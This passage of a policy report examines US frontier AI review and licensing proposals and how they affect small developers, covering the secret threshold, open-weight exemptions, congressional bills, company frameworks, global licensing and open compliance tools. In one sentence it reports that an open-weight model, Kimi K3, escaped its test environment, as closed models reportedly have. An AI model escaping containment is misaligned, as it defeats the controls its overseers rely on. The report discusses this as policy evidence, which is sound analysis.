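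The administration presents the order as the opposite of regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as advancing innovation and strengthening cybersecurity, and the order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". In September Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". The June episodes can be reconciled with this account, since the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under a separate power and over a particular security flaw, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

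The order's text supports the administration's position. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, likewise describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. OpenAI's behaviour supports Conner's position, because the company treated approval as necessary when it changed its launch plan at the government's request and then waited for clearance. Conner's claim that OpenAI did so out of fear of Anthropic's fate is plausible, but it is an inference. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

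Both episodes happened before the framework existed, so they are better evidence of how officials behaved in a crisis than of how the finished system works. The clearest sign that developers do not need approval would be one declining the review and releasing a covered model without consequences. Until that happens, a cautious investor will assume that a new developer needs approval, whatever the order calls the review.

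### Protections for entrants

The order is public, but almost everything known about the framework comes from people who described it to reporters, mostly anonymously. The table lists information from the order and from these accounts separately.

| Protection | Executive Order 14409 | August framework, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tier for small developers | None | None reported, though open-weight models appear to be outside it |
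| Fee waiver | No fee mentioned | No fee reported |
| Sunset clause | None | Unknown |
| Scheduled threshold review | None | Unknown |
| Open compliance tools | None, and the test is classified | Unknown |
| Appeal | None | Unknown |

The missing sunset clause matters less than it would in a statute, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But an entrant raising money for a two-year project gains little from a rule that might disappear next month or last for a decade.

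The order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" their test, so they can presumably adjust the threshold as models improve. They don't have to follow a schedule or announce changes. If they lowered the threshold, a small developer might discover the change only when it asked about its next model.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government. Before finishing a model, a developer may ask whether it will be covered. This is the order's most useful provision for a newcomer, but agencies have no deadline for answering and have to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

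The order's trigger is better designed than those in the state laws because it is based on capability, so low revenue does not exempt the developer of a dangerous model. The government also runs the test, which spares the developer the cost of designing one. But the test covers only hacking, and a company that would rather not know its model's abilities can decline to take part.

### Secret thresholds as a barrier to entry

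A secret threshold is a larger handicap for newcomers than for companies that submit models regularly. Suppose developers have their own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, that roughly tracks the government's, and the secret threshold is equivalent to a score of 62. A company that has submitted models scoring 50, 60 and 65, and learned that only the last was covered, knows that the threshold lies between 60 and 65. A newcomer with a model that scores 55 doesn't know this, so it has to either budget for a review it will not face or risk wrongly assuming that its model is exempt.

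The leading companies began with an advantage because, as with drug approvals, the companies most familiar to officials have the best idea of what officials want. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing.

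The 30-day wait is moderate. A start-up with $60 million that spends $5 million a month would use 8% of its money during that time, compared with 25% during the 90 days in the May draft. However, the 30 days cover only the period before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before its public release.

Two reported details would make the review more expensive for a small company. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The review cannot then overlap with the last months of development, so the company has to fund the whole wait after it has done most of its other spending. Submitted models would also stay in high-security environments, with limits on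 which staff could use them. Google could assign its researchers to another strong model for a month, but a start-up may have only one.

Start-ups that build products on other companies' models face a different disadvantage. When a model goes first to a few trusted partners, those partners can develop products with it while their competitors wait. Officials and leading developers are more likely to choose a large bank or software company than a ten-person firm unknown in Washington. Conner adds that no public rule would stop an administration from favouring a political ally, or a company in which the president's family had invested.

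The government has reasons to keep the test questions secret. If the test were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might reveal software flaws that the government knows about. These reasons do not justify hiding who should apply, what evidence to bring or how long each stage takes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations signed on 9 September, makes roughly the same distinction. It accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but asks it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

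### The briefing and the government-approved model

Smaller developers complain first about who got to see the rules. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, takes this point from Gold, so it is not independent evidence. The White House's refusal to publish the text is well documented, though, and companies that weren't invited have no official way to read it.

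The second complaint comes from some small and open-source developers, who fear that business customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved", even though the government has not legally approved any model. Nobody has published sales data that would show whether this is happening, but websites similarly favoured the best-known vendors after the GDPR took effect. A hospital's lawyers may well ask whether the NSA has examined a model, and an exemption would reassure them less than an examination.

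The Joint Commitment could have a similar effect. It binds only its six signatories, so a small developer need not set up a board committee to oversee its controls. But if insurers and large customers begin to expect the same audits from everyone, the small developer will have to pay for them under a standard it had no part in negotiating, although it would be free to offer customers something better. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

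### The treatment of open-weight models

The framework also seems to favour some entrants. Companies that are behind the leaders often attract users by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the day after the August briefing, that such models would be exempt. According to Nolan, the framework covers only models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk. The state-of-the-art condition would also exempt closed models from developers that have not caught up, but the person who described the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the term.

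Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports more narrowly that the text rules out interpreting it as restricting open models *once they have been released*. That wording would not settle whether a developer should submit an open model before release. Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit their models, or what submitting them would mean in practice.

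An exemption could be valuable. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had proposed regulating frontier developers by their research spending, argues in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 26 June) that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts four months and ends when a rival releases an equally good model, a 30-day delay removes a quarter of it. A rival exempt from the review loses nothing. The review would therefore cost the leaders more than their challengers, unless customers valued the approval enough to make up for it.

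But the exemption depends on how a company releases its model, not on the company's size. Meta or Nvidia could use it, while a start-up that needs to charge for access to a closed model could not. The exemption also helps foreign competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models are largely Chinese, and that the administration seems to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework is a scheme for cooperation before release and was never suited to Chinese models. Officials are considering other measures against Chinese models, such as limits on access and government purchases.

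The safety case for the exemption is weak. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because it ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Review before release is therefore most valuable for the models that appear to be exempt. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including them, and points out that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment much as closed models have. If officials include them, a free and fast test would protect small developers better than the present exemption, because it would also give their customers some evidence about safety.

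### Proposed reforms

Publishing the framework would be the simplest reform. It would help small developers at almost no cost, although a published threshold can still be unfair. A deadline would also help. Like the International Seabed Authority, the White House could promise to treat silence as approval, so that a developer may release its model if the 30 days pass without an objection.

Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and then write rules for frontier models. He would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He would apply the same safeguards to restrictions on open models. Court review would give developers the appeal they now lack, but it would still favour companies that can afford to litigate, and a start-up might run out of money before the judge ruled. Representative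 Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian agency.

Ball's essay goes furthest towards replacing the review. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would work as an involuntary licence, and in late June he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get one. He expected officials to refuse every request for a broad release until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since they cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before finishing the framework. But he was right about the uncertainty, because the public still doesn't know what persuaded them.

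Ball proposes that Congress turn the state disclosure laws into a federal law and that private auditors check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. The government would license the auditors instead of the models. It could then require the largest developers to obtain certificates, or reward those that do with protection from some lawsuits or with government contracts. Ball prefers private bodies because they can pay technical experts more than agencies can and may find it easier to win trust abroad. He would also have them audit the whole company, partly because a capability that needs enormous computing power today will need far less in 18 months.

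An entrant would gain published requirements and a choice of auditors, and would no longer depend on access to the White House. Two of the older problems would remain. The first standards would be the leading developers' own frameworks, which Ball defends by arguing that nobody else can write good ones yet. He also expects that few large corporations would use an uncertified developer's models and that such a developer would struggle to get insurance. He intends this as an incentive to comply, but a small company that the law exempted would, in practice, still need the certificate. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which, like Anthropic and Google, had expressed support for the broad idea.

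Trump still opposed federal legislation on frontier AI at the end of September, according to Duball. Conner had suggested that the next Congress make hearings on the review a top priority if the current one would not hold them. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, so hearings could begin in 2027, but any resulting bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

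## Proposed AI licences: who would be covered and what small developers would get

Congress could draw on several existing proposals if it decided to replace the White House review with a law. Members have introduced two bills that would let officials keep some frontier models off the market, and Anthropic and Google each published a plan in June 2026. *Certified Safe* (2024) has the fullest design for a true licence, describing how a regulator could approve AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft.

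### What the authority could block

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission to train a model and again to release it. Before training, it would submit the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow, and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for a legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments. The regulator would check the results and, if satisfied, set the conditions for release.

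The other four proposals would require less. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and nobody could release a covered system without taking part. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including training data and the model's weights. Officials would report the risks they found but would have no power to refuse a model that did badly. They would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing, within 360 days.

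The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let developers release models without approval. The commerce secretary could then suspend any model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September.

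Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) gives legislators a range of options. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, used an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluation showed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from further releases until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first.

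Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would give the work to the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body funded by developers. A federal agency would supervise FARO, as the SEC supervises FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Once standards exist, FARO could require independent audits of the models themselves.

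| Proposal | Coverage | Fees | Help for small developers | Expiry date | Threshold review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a compute threshold (10^26 FLOP) | User fees | Subsidies paid from the fees | None in its plans for resources and competition | Regulator may raise or lower the threshold; no schedule |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | None | None | Programme ends after seven years unless renewed | None scheduled; a new definition needs a vote of Congress |
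| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers of developer, starting at 10^26 FLOP | Large developers pay for a register | Fewer duties and no fee in the lowest tier | None | Every two years; thresholds can only rise |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | None | Exemption only | None | At least yearly |
| Google's FARO | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, until a capability test replaces that figure | Industry pays; no formula for dividing the cost | None | None | None scheduled |

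### Who pays, and what expires

Only *Certified Safe* proposes spending part of the fees on subsidies for small firms and new entrants. It calls their burden a "shallow challenge" that a regulator can easily relieve. The sums look manageable. Suppose approval costs a developer $20 million per model, and incumbents submit ten models a year and entrants two. Paying half the entrants' costs would take $20 million a year, or $2 million for each model an incumbent submits. This subsidy would cover much more than the fee, which is all the American drug waiver covers.

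Money would not solve the problem of familiarity, and two other suggestions in *Certified Safe* might make it worse. The regulator could apply lighter requirements to models it considers less risky, based partly on the firm's history, and could ask "more trusted developers" to supply automated tests. Both would save the regulator work, but they would also give established companies a faster review and some say over how the regulator tests their rivals.

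Google's plan raises a similar problem, because industry representatives would sit on FARO's board beside independent directors. That board could end up writing the capability test that decides which companies must join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that only neutral, non-industry money should fund the work of specifying what counts as safe. This would weaken the influence of industry funders, but someone else, most likely taxpayers, would then have to pay for any relief to entrants.

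Graylin and Rosenwasser relay a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, and that the White House was reviewing the plan in July. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's version "thoughtful". Their companies would probably have seats on such a board, so their approval is weak evidence of how it would treat newcomers.

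The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the only proposal with a sunset clause, which ends the testing programme after seven years but does not repeal the ban on releasing a model without taking part in it. A court would probably not enforce a duty that nobody could fulfil, but investors would prefer a bill that ended both the programme and the ban. Changing the 10^26 threshold would be harder than letting the programme end. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

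The FRONTIER Act's time limits on emergency orders protect individual developers from long suspensions, but they do not affect outdated duties, which continue until Congress changes them. The bill's threshold review does more to protect entrants, because every two years an official must decide whether to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds and publish the reasons. The official cannot lower the thresholds.

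That restriction conflicts with the official's instructions to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities then expected at 10^26 FLOP would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If anything like that happens, dangerous models will fall below the threshold and only a new act of Congress will bring them back. *Certified Safe* would let its regulator move the threshold in either direction, which is less comfortable for small developers but better suited to the risk.

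### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it either earns more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue figure would rise with inflation, but the framework does not index the spending figure. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and others. The framework does not specify whether the agency could then change the figures itself. According to the framework, legislators may want a threshold based on capabilities once dangerous models take less compute to train.

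The compute condition excludes few companies that meet the spending condition. At the prices used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a company with a billion-dollar research budget can easily afford it. The condition mainly excludes companies that earn a lot from AI without training large models, such as a software firm whose products run on someone else's model.

A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had suggested lower limits, such as annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic asked start-ups for their views and recommended periodic review. A developer with $300 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending would have been covered under those limits but is exempt under the new ones. A company with modest revenue that spends $1 billion on data centres but much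 less on research is also exempt, because the 2026 test leaves out capital spending.

The duties grew heavier in the same period. The 2025 plan mainly covered disclosure, whereas the 2026 framework adds outside evaluators, security requirements and possible government power to block a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* justifies the heavier duties by the speed of progress, noting that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. Raising the revenue threshold makes sense when the duties become more expensive, and $500 million is also the figure in the state laws.

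### Four developers, four tests

The tests are easiest to compare on particular companies. These four are hypothetical:

- **A leading lab** trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $10 billion on research.
- **A challenger** trains one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $30 million and spends $1.2 billion on research.
- **A small team** adapts an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses 10^22 FLOP of its own, which costs about $14,000, and earns $2 million.
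- **A retailer** trains a small model to forecast demand, using 10^23 FLOP. It earns $50 billion from its shops and spends $20 million on AI research.

The compute test in the table has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts only the developer's own computing. The revenue test covers any company that uses AI and has total revenue above $500 million.

| Developer | Compute test | Revenue test | SB 53 | Anthropic's test |
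|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Covered | Covered | Heavy tier | Covered |
| Challenger | Covered | Exempt | Light tier | Covered |
| Small team | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Retailer | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

A revenue test alone works worst, since it covers the retailer's forecasting model and misses the challenger's frontier model. Adding a compute condition excludes the retailer. But suppose the retailer trained a larger model, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and used it as a shopping assistant. Coverage under Anthropic's test would then depend on whether sales made through the assistant count as "AI-derived" revenue, a term the framework does not define. California avoids that question by counting all revenue, so a retailer that crossed 10^26 FLOP would fall into the heavy tier.

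The small team is exempt from all four tests, but the bills in Congress protect it less well. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and does not define the phrase. If the team's changes qualify, it must join the federal programme before releasing its version. The minimum fine for releasing without joining is $1 million a day, so two days would cost the team a year's revenue.

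It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would cover the same team. The Act adds the compute from the original training run to the compute from later fine-tuning, but a company that did only the fine-tuning may not count as having "trained" a frontier model. If the team were covered, it would have to publish a report on its version and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. It could also be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasted, whereas under the state laws only large developers face penalties.

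According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft had a revenue threshold even for the lowest tier, but the bill as introduced has none for that tier. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. This is true of the two upper tiers. Restoring a revenue condition to the lowest tier would exempt the small team, but also a rich developer with no sales. It would be better to state that fine-tuning counts only above a set amount of the developer's own compute.

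### The well-funded challenger

Exempting the small team does little for competition at the frontier, because the team depends on a model that someone else trained. The challenger is the company most likely to take business from the leading lab, but under Anthropic's test it has the same duties as that lab, even if the exemption for small developers works as intended.

The FRONTIER Act would treat the challenger differently because a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending condition to move up a tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. If the challenger has just begun selling, its annual revenue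 of $30 million would keep it in the lowest tier at first, but at that rate it would enter the middle tier during its second year. A developer with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even after spending $10 billion.

Under OpenAI's *AI policy window*, frontier rules would apply to a handful of "well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups or to developers "nowhere near the frontier". A well-resourced start-up close to the frontier fits both the covered and the exempt descriptions, so legislators who adopt this language will have to decide which one determines whether the rules apply.

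The safety case for covering the challenger is strong. At the earlier prices, its budget would pay for four training runs of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at $280 million each. Its low revenue would not make those models, or stolen copies of them, any safer. It may also have less experience securing models and more need to show its investors a product quickly, though this will vary by company. An exemption would also attract investment. An incumbent could take a minority stake in an exempt laboratory, leave the riskiest work to it, and license the results.

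Fixed compliance costs are a weak argument on the other side, since $10 million a year is only 0.8% of the challenger's research budget. Delay is a much bigger threat. The challenger spends $100 million a month on research alone, so a three-month suspension would use up $300 million, or 30 years' worth of compliance costs. The leading lab would earn about $5 billion from its existing models in that time. A legislator who wants to protect this kind of entrant should therefore worry more about how quickly officials decide than about the entrant's paperwork.

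The proposals differ in how well they protect developers from delay. The FRONTIER Act gives a suspended developer a hearing and a decision within 30 days of its application, and requires the government to justify the order. But courts normally can't review a provisional order before the final one, so the developer could lose more than a month even if the secretary was wrong. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes participation in testing a condition of release but sets no deadline for the testing, so officials could hold up a model by keeping its evaluation open.

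OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require a government evaluation of every covered model before release, with a firm deadline. The evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if officials did not finish in time (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The deadline protects a challenger from a slow agency, but it also allows the release of models that nobody outside the company has finished checking. Khan calls the evaluation and audit requirements a "tollbooth" at the moment a start-up enters the frontier tier, and notes that the blueprint specifies neither the threshold nor who pays.

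A shortage of evaluators could delay releases even under a law with no waiting period. Anthropic accepts that the market for independent evaluation is not yet mature, but would require developers to start using evaluators within six months of enactment. The few qualified organisations may already be working for the leading labs. If a newcomer could not hire one, the agency could treat the missing evaluation as a violation and forbid the newcomer's next release. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its strictest assessments apply only to very large developers and begin only a year after the government has licensed an organisation with the capacity to do them.

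Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers. Random assignment would stop incumbents from reserving the best evaluators. If companies paid into the fund in proportion to revenue, the challenger would contribute 0.15% as much as the leading lab. If a law combined these measures with a firm deadline, it could cover the challenger fully without adding much to its rivals' lead.

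### One licence for the whole world

A developer with customers in many places also faces the fixed cost of preparing separate evidence for each regulator. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this cost within the United States by stopping states from imposing their own duties on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Anthropic opposes such a ban unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework. OpenAI's blueprint includes a similar ban, and Khan warns that Congress could remove the state laws years before the federal evaluations were ready. Proposals for an international regulator would also lower costs but increase dependence on a single authority.

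In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed such a regulator, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, for projects above some level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers released a model. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licence or audit. This would exempt the small team, but it is unclear whether it would exempt the challenger, because the proposal gives no number for the threshold.

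In the same year, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a different structure called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify countries, instead of firms or models, by checking whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Similarly, in civil aviation, an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

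A single worldwide licence saves the most for a company that sells everywhere. Suppose a national application costs $1 million and a global one, which has to satisfy every member, costs $3 million. A company selling in 20 countries would save $17 million, which matters far more to a start-up than to Google. But start-ups usually begin in one country. Under national licensing, a start-up would pay $1 million, start selling and use the income to pay for its next application. Under global licensing, it would pay $2 million more before it had earned anything. A lower fee for companies that sell in only one country could fix that.

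A single global licensor's errors would be harder to correct than those of several national regulators. If each regulator had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, a global licensor would shut out one safe model in ten. Five national regulators deciding independently would all refuse the same safe model only once in 100,000 cases. A company refused in one country could sell in another, and its record there would be evidence that the refusal was wrong. Real regulators read each other's decisions and make similar mistakes, so the true advantage is smaller, but an entrant with one product would still value the chance to apply elsewhere.

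Having a single licensor makes it less likely that a dangerous model is approved somewhere. If each regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly approving such a model, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 41%. But having several regulators can limit the damage from a wrong approval. Certified Safe gives the example of Frances Kelsey, an FDA official who rejected an application to sell thalidomide, a drug that turned out to cause birth defects. Most of the harm occurred abroad, where regulators had allowed the drug. A worldwide licensor that made the same mistake would have exposed American families as well.

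That protection works only when the harm stays where the product is sold. A drug approved in Germany mostly affects patients in Germany, but someone could use a model approved in one country to attack computers or start an epidemic in another. So for the most dangerous abilities, even the strictest regulator gives its own citizens limited protection unless other regulators follow. This is the best argument for a worldwide standard, but it applies to only a few risks and does not justify a worldwide licence for models that might discriminate in hiring or give bad legal advice.

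Jurisdictional certification keeps several licensors but holds them all to a minimum standard. A country could add fee waivers or a faster review without a treaty amendment, which can take many years, as it has in the seabed regime. The main drawback for entrants is that a company depends on its government's record as well as its own. If a country lost its certificate, a careful start-up there could lose its export markets and chip supply, while a multinational could move the work to an office in a certified country.

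Google proposes a third arrangement, in which foreign governments would automatically accept models that FARO had verified. Mutual recognition gives a small company access to many markets for the cost of one review. But every member must then accept models that the most lenient licensor wrongly approved, and companies will seek out that licensor, as the seabed tribunal feared they would seek out lenient sponsors. If only FARO's approvals counted, it would in effect become the global licensor, with American companies on its board.

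Separate national decisions based on shared evidence would avoid much of this. A developer would run an agreed set of tests once and send the results to every regulator, and each regulator would decide for itself. If the tests made up $800,000 of a $1 million application, applying in 20 countries would cost $4.8 million instead of $20 million. A company refused in one country could still sell in the others. Governments would have to agree on the tests but could differ on how much risk to accept.

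## Open compliance tools: shared tests, templates and automated filings

Regulators that wanted to share evidence would need tests they all accepted, and someone would have to write them. Fee waivers and subsidies change who pays for that work but don't make it less expensive. A free tool reduces the total work, because one organisation does once what every applicant would otherwise do separately.

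Suppose each of 20 developers would spend $500,000 writing tests for dangerous abilities, or $10 million in all. If a public body writes the tests for $3 million and each developer spends $100,000 adapting them, the total falls to $5 million and each developer saves $400,000. Because the tests are open to developers of any size, no company has to stay small to keep using them.

Open compliance tools help more when more of a licence's cost comes from work that firms can share. If the tools save $2.5 million of a $10 million yearly cost, a company with $40 million in revenue spends 18.75% of its revenue on the licence instead of 25%, but it still has to pay $7.5 million.

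| Part of compliance | What a free tool can supply | What each firm still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Standard wording | Staff who decide what to promise, and then do it |
| Tests | Tasks, scoring and software | Computing, and experts to interpret the results |
| Filings | A common format and an automatic check for errors | Collecting accurate data |
| Security | A list of measures | Engineers and equipment |
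| Outside evaluation | A standard list of what to examine | The evaluator's time |

Officials can help with the items in the right-hand column by advising firms individually, as European drug regulators do for small companies, but this takes up an official's time for each firm.

### METR's templates

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has written a template for the safety framework that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice expect from developers. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so any company can copy it without payment or credit. A key shows which passages come from the EU's rules, which from SB 53 and which from neither, so a newcomer can tell the legal requirements from METR's additions.

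A company could use some of the text unchanged, such as the descriptions of the four main risks. Other passages would commit it to expensive work. The November 2025 version calls for light tests at several points in development, including every doubling of "effective compute", a measure that usually counts better algorithms as well as more computing. A run that goes from 10^24 to 10^26 doubles six times, so it needs at least six rounds of tests. The August version has an example tier for models that succeed half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it, which might cost millions.

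METR also leaves gaps in the template in square brackets, including one for the developer to justify the timing of its tests. METR neither recommends the template nor considers it state of the art. Because California's law penalises broken promises, a company in the law's heavy tier should delete any it can't keep. The company will still need a lawyer, though the template will save some drafting.

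METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* suits most entrants better because it is for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and has separate measures for models at the frontier. Users of either template are hard to count because nobody has to credit public-domain text.

### Inspect and AI Verify

The UK government's AI Security Institute released its test software, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, records what the model does and scores the result. According to the OECD's *Inspect*, evaluators can reuse components from one test in another, and the software covers coding, reasoning and work by AI agents, among other things. A small developer can therefore run someone else's test without building its own testing software.

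AISI runs many of its own frontier evaluations on Inspect, which is the best evidence that the software is used and gives AISI a reason to maintain it. AISI has since published a playbook of its methods. In October 2026 it added Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. Transect should reduce the expert time a test needs, though AISI's announcement includes no estimate of the reduction.

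Running the tests still costs money. Suppose a developer runs each of 500 tasks ten times, because a model's answers vary. If each attempt uses 2 million tokens at $10 per million, one round costs $100,000. Tests of dangerous abilities also need a secure environment. On 1 October, AISI, a government institute, described recent improvements to its own environment and the work that remained, so a company of 30 people can't expect to download a finished one.

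Singapore's AI Verify has a wider scope and less to do with frontier risks. The government piloted it with companies in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist about how a company manages its AI, and produces a report that the company can show customers. The first version could not test large language models, so its maintainers later added a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot.

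The AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, maintains the software. More than 50 companies had shown interest by the 2023 release, but that is weak evidence of use and no evidence of savings. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a licensor that adopted it would still have the harder task of deciding what counts as safe enough.

### FedRAMP 20x: cost and time

FedRAMP is much closer to a licence. Since 2011 it has approved cloud services for US federal agencies, which are supposed to use only approved ones. Under the older process, a company writes a security plan, pays an accredited assessor to check it, and usually finds an agency to sponsor the application. These plans often exceed 800 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025).

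The best cost figures for that process are in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors. Eight providers, three of them small businesses, estimated that they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million, with an average of about $1.5 million. Their estimates covered different costs. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its systems.

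The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, a new service could expect to wait two to three years, assuming it found a sponsor. The final review alone took more than a year.

FedRAMP announced a new process, 20x, in March 2025. It replaces the long plan with "key security indicators", such as whether a service limits the network traffic it accepts. Software collects the evidence and keeps it up to date, and FedRAMP aimed to check at least 80% of the requirements automatically. It published standard data formats for the filings in June 2026 and a free checker that runs in a web browser in July. The checker can find formatting errors before a reviewer sees the file, but it doesn't verify that the statements in the file are true.

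Teuscher, who led several applications in the first pilot, needed only one or two full-time engineers. He reports that 20x reduces time and cost but does not say by how much. He could draw on AI tools and evidence from earlier audits, which a new company may not have.

There are no official cost figures for 20x to compare with GAO's. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that companies and assessors report what assessments cost, because the programme "has no insight into these costs" (*RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*). It dropped the plan five weeks later (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026), although the law requires it to review these costs regularly.

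By September 2025, the final review had fallen to less than 30 days, but this was for FedRAMP's older process, not 20x. FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and stopped trying to remove every risk at the last stage. That year it approved 131 services through the older process and 13 through 20x, so most of the early improvement came from more reviewers and a less demanding final check.

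Automation may have helped more since then. Applications for the main tier of 20x, Class C, opened on 31 August 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that the AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certificate about two months later. Those two months exclude the time Perplexity spent preparing. 20x also took time to build, and its first full certificate of any kind came more than 17 months after the program was announced.

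### Did small vendors gain?

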